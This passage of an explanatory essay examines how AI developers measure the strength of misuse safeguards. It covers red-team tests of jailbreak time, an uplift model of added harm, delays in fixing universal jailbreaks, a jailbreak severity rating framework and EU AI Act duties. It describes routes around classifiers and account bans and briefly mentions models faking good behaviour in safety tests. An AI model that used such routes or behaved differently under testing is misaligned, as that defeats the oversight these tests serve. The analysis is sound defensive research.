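The experts write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the answers from the protected assistant, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Plotting each red-teamer's results gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours worked. The curve is more informative than a success rate because it shows whether the first answer took two hours and the other 49 followed in minutes, as they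 might with a universal jailbreak, or whether each answer took two hours.

Account bans would disrupt this test, because banned red-teamers couldn't keep looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds time to their score. A second red team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks to measure how much time to add. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the red team can't use, such as buying stolen identities.

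The test also has to account for the developer's fixes. Clymer and colleagues suppose the developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it to fulfil every request in one afternoon, whereas a real novice might benefit from only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore also updates the classifiers whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled as many requests as a novice could use in a day. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different red-teamers to see how long each variation survives.

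### The uplift model

The developer now knows how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. The uplift model turns this into an estimate of additional harm:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a novice has made, and Q is the number they make per hour with an unprotected assistant, so r/Q is the time those requests take without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time spent getting around the safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance that the novice's project succeeds after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. According to the equation, the novice reaches the same chance of success with safeguards, but E(r) hours later.

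The expected harm is then

> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's equation for the second case has p_pre where the definitions call for the curve without an assistant, apparently a misprint.)

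This simplified example uses invented numbers and replaces the smooth curves with a single rule that anyone who puts in the necessary hours succeeds and nobody else does. Of 100 would-be misusers, 5 would persist for the 300 hours the project takes without AI. An unprotected assistant cuts the work to 100 hours, and 30 would persist that long. Getting around safeguards adds 150 hours, for a total of 250, and 8 would persist that long.

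| Situation | Hours needed | People who persist | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 5 | |
| Unprotected assistant | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 250 | 8 | 3 |

The safeguards reduce the number of additional misusers from 25 to 3, even though everyone who keeps trying eventually gets past them. A control can therefore be worth having even if expert red-teamers always break it. But the result depends as much on people's patience as on the control. If 20 people rather than 8 were willing to spend 250 hours, the same safeguards would leave 15 additional misusers.

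### When someone shares a universal jailbreak

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the whole delay, the project takes 100 hours again and the added number returns to 25. The resulting harm depends on how soon the company blocks the jailbreak and how fast people work.

Suppose each misuser works ten hours a week and starts on the day the jailbreak appears. While the jailbreak works, they make progress at full speed. Once the company blocks it, each remaining hour of useful work again takes two and a half hours. The number of people who persist falls linearly from 30 at 100 hours to 8 at 250 hours.

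| The jailbreak works for | Hours needed | People who persist | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 250 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 week | 235 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 weeks | 190 | 17 | 12 |
| 10 weeks or more | 100 | 30 | 25 |

A fix after four weeks comes too late for full-time misusers, who work 40 hours a week and finish in two and a half weeks. A widely publicised jailbreak may also attract people who would never have tried without it. If another 100 joined in and the jailbreak stayed open, 60 would persist, compared with 5 without the assistant, an increase of 55.

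Clymer and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation of a safeguard that suddenly fails. With their example settings, the yearly risk took about three months to exceed the threshold, because novices needed time to complete their projects. They conclude that a developer who responds within one month would act soon enough. The three-month figure depends on those settings and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

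The developer in their example tests the assistant before release and doesn't release it if its estimated risk is above T. After release, the red team keeps working, sometimes for months, and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks as a misuser would. If the estimate is on course to exceed T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The safety case therefore depends on how the company will behave as well as on the control, so a company that dismissed its red team after launch could not use it, even if it had tested thoroughly beforehand.

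### Is the red team as able as real misusers?

The estimate depends on the 150 hours that the red team needed. If real misusers needed only 50 hours, the project would take 150 hours, about 23 people would persist, and the assistant would add 18 misusers instead of 3.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make the red team strong enough by hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. Red team members should not own shares in the company, because a shareholder may not want to delay a launch. They should know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. The developer can also give them the correct answers to the requests, which makes the test easier for them than for a novice who can't tell when the model is wrong.

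These measures make it plausible that the average red-teamer is better than the average novice, which is an assumption of the safety case. But the average novice doesn't have to find a jailbreak, only copy one that somebody more talented has posted. The gap between a typical red-teamer and the best attacker can be large, as the UK institute showed with its automated attack on classifiers that had survived thousands of hours of human testing. Continued searching and a well-paid bounty help detect the problem, but only after it has started.

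The company can test this premise by putting a known weakness into a private copy of the assistant and timing how long the red team takes to find it. If they need three weeks to find something that outsiders found in two days on another system, the 150-hour figure is probably too high. The company should also look at the fastest red-teamer's time, not just the average. If one person needs 10 hours and everyone else needs about 160, 10 hours is the better guide to how long attackers will need after a method spreads.

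### Are the test requests representative?

Suppose the experts wrote 50 requests, and the safeguards delayed the red team by three hours on each, for a total of 150 hours. But suppose the experts overlooked a second route to the same weapon that relies on ordinary-sounding chemistry questions. The safeguards might delay a misuser on that route by only an hour per request, or 50 hours in total. The assistant would then again add about 18 misusers, even though the red team did nothing wrong.

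The more routes to harm there are, the harder it is to write a representative set of tasks. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with the rest. Someone then has to show, through experiments or expert judgement, that the chosen tasks are the easiest. The questions in Anthropic's first bounty varied so much in difficulty that choosing different ones could have considerably changed an estimate based on them.

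The model also assumes that people make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not the assistant has safeguards. Real misusers can adapt. For example, they might look up whatever the assistant refuses in a textbook, and ask the assistant only to explain the textbook. Letting red-teamers fulfil the requests in any order makes the test somewhat more conservative, because a real project may need a difficult answer before an easy one is useful. But this doesn't help if the set of requests leaves out the necessary questions.

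### Will the fixes arrive in time?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The delay before they know may therefore matter more than the time they take to fix it. In the example with part-time misusers, a company that repairs its classifier in a day but takes four weeks to hear of the jailbreak still ends up with about 12 more misusers. The safety case measures response time from the day the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer also needs evidence about how long it takes to identify that risk.

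Some weaknesses take longer to repair. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability of the model may have no fix in the near term. The company running the assistant would then have to restrict access to it, perhaps for all customers. Because that decision will be expensive and unpopular, the company should settle before launch who can order the restriction and at what level of risk. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before it is needed.

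A fix also has to work against more than the exact jailbreak that someone reported. Giving several variations to different red-teamers tests for this. If the company retrains the classifier and a lightly edited version still gets through, it should count the jailbreak as open.

### What the estimate leaves out

The uplift model compares releasing the assistant with not releasing it, but other assistants may already be available in either case. As *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out, an attacker whom one model refuses can move to the next. If a competitor's unprotected assistant already reduces the work to 100 hours, 30 people will persist whatever the company does, so its own assistant adds nobody, even without safeguards. Every company could make this argument by pointing to another, and then none would have a reason to add safeguards. A company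 that relies on this argument should also report the estimate with competing assistants excluded.

The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues argue that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Their evidence dates from 2024, so a developer needs new evidence for a more capable model.

They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that cautious assumptions at every step can exaggerate the risk and burden companies for no benefit. The number of people willing to spend 250 hours on a weapon is especially hard to estimate because they can't be surveyed. The model is most useful for comparing decisions, such as whether to spend money on stronger classifiers or faster fixes. If a decision changes when the estimate of people's patience moves from 8 to 12, the company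 should not base it on the model alone.

### Rating the jailbreaks that people find

Once the assistant is in use, the company will receive reports of jailbreaks and must decide which ones need urgent action. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose. Kumari's *Explained* describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The framework does not cover chemical weapons.

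The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the established system for rating software flaws. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
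| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. They combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower that rating. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline may score 0 for capability gain because criminals already sell that service. The Forum says such a jailbreak still needs attention under a company's ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

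The draft resembles a scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026, after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. On Anthropic's scale, reviewers may raise a calculated rating, for instance if several jailbreaks are more dangerous together, but may not lower it.

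A rating that depends on what other tools can do is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it has problems as evidence about a control. The rating falls when a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards, even though the control hasn't improved. Someone also has to keep testing competing models, or old ratings will be wrong. To award a 3 for capability gain, a reviewer must compare the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards. Usually only the developer can run that model, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's rating of a flaw in its own product.

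Adding the scores may also hide important differences. A jailbreak that gives specialists the model's full abilities across many kinds of attack, but is hard to find and use, could score 3, 3, 0 and 0. One that gives beginners a little help with a few tasks could score 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6, but the first requires watching a few skilled groups, while the second requires a quick public fix. The special weight on capability gain may separate them, but publishing all four scores would be more reliable.

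Software security has had similar trouble with single ratings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses lessons from CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. CVSS rates a flaw's severity, which is only one part of deciding how to respond. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will soon exploit the flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act given its own circumstances.

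### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It does not set an attack success rate, a query budget or a level of attacker.

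According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

A general chat assistant is not usually a high-risk system in this sense, but the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind these assistants. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must carry out and document adversarial testing. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

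Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who follow its Safety and Security chapter need safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or retraining, given how they release the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore has to consider that anyone who downloads them could retrain the model, which users of a chat-only product cannot do. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might write up its approach. It draws mainly on this chapter, but METR cautions that it may not fully comply with the code.
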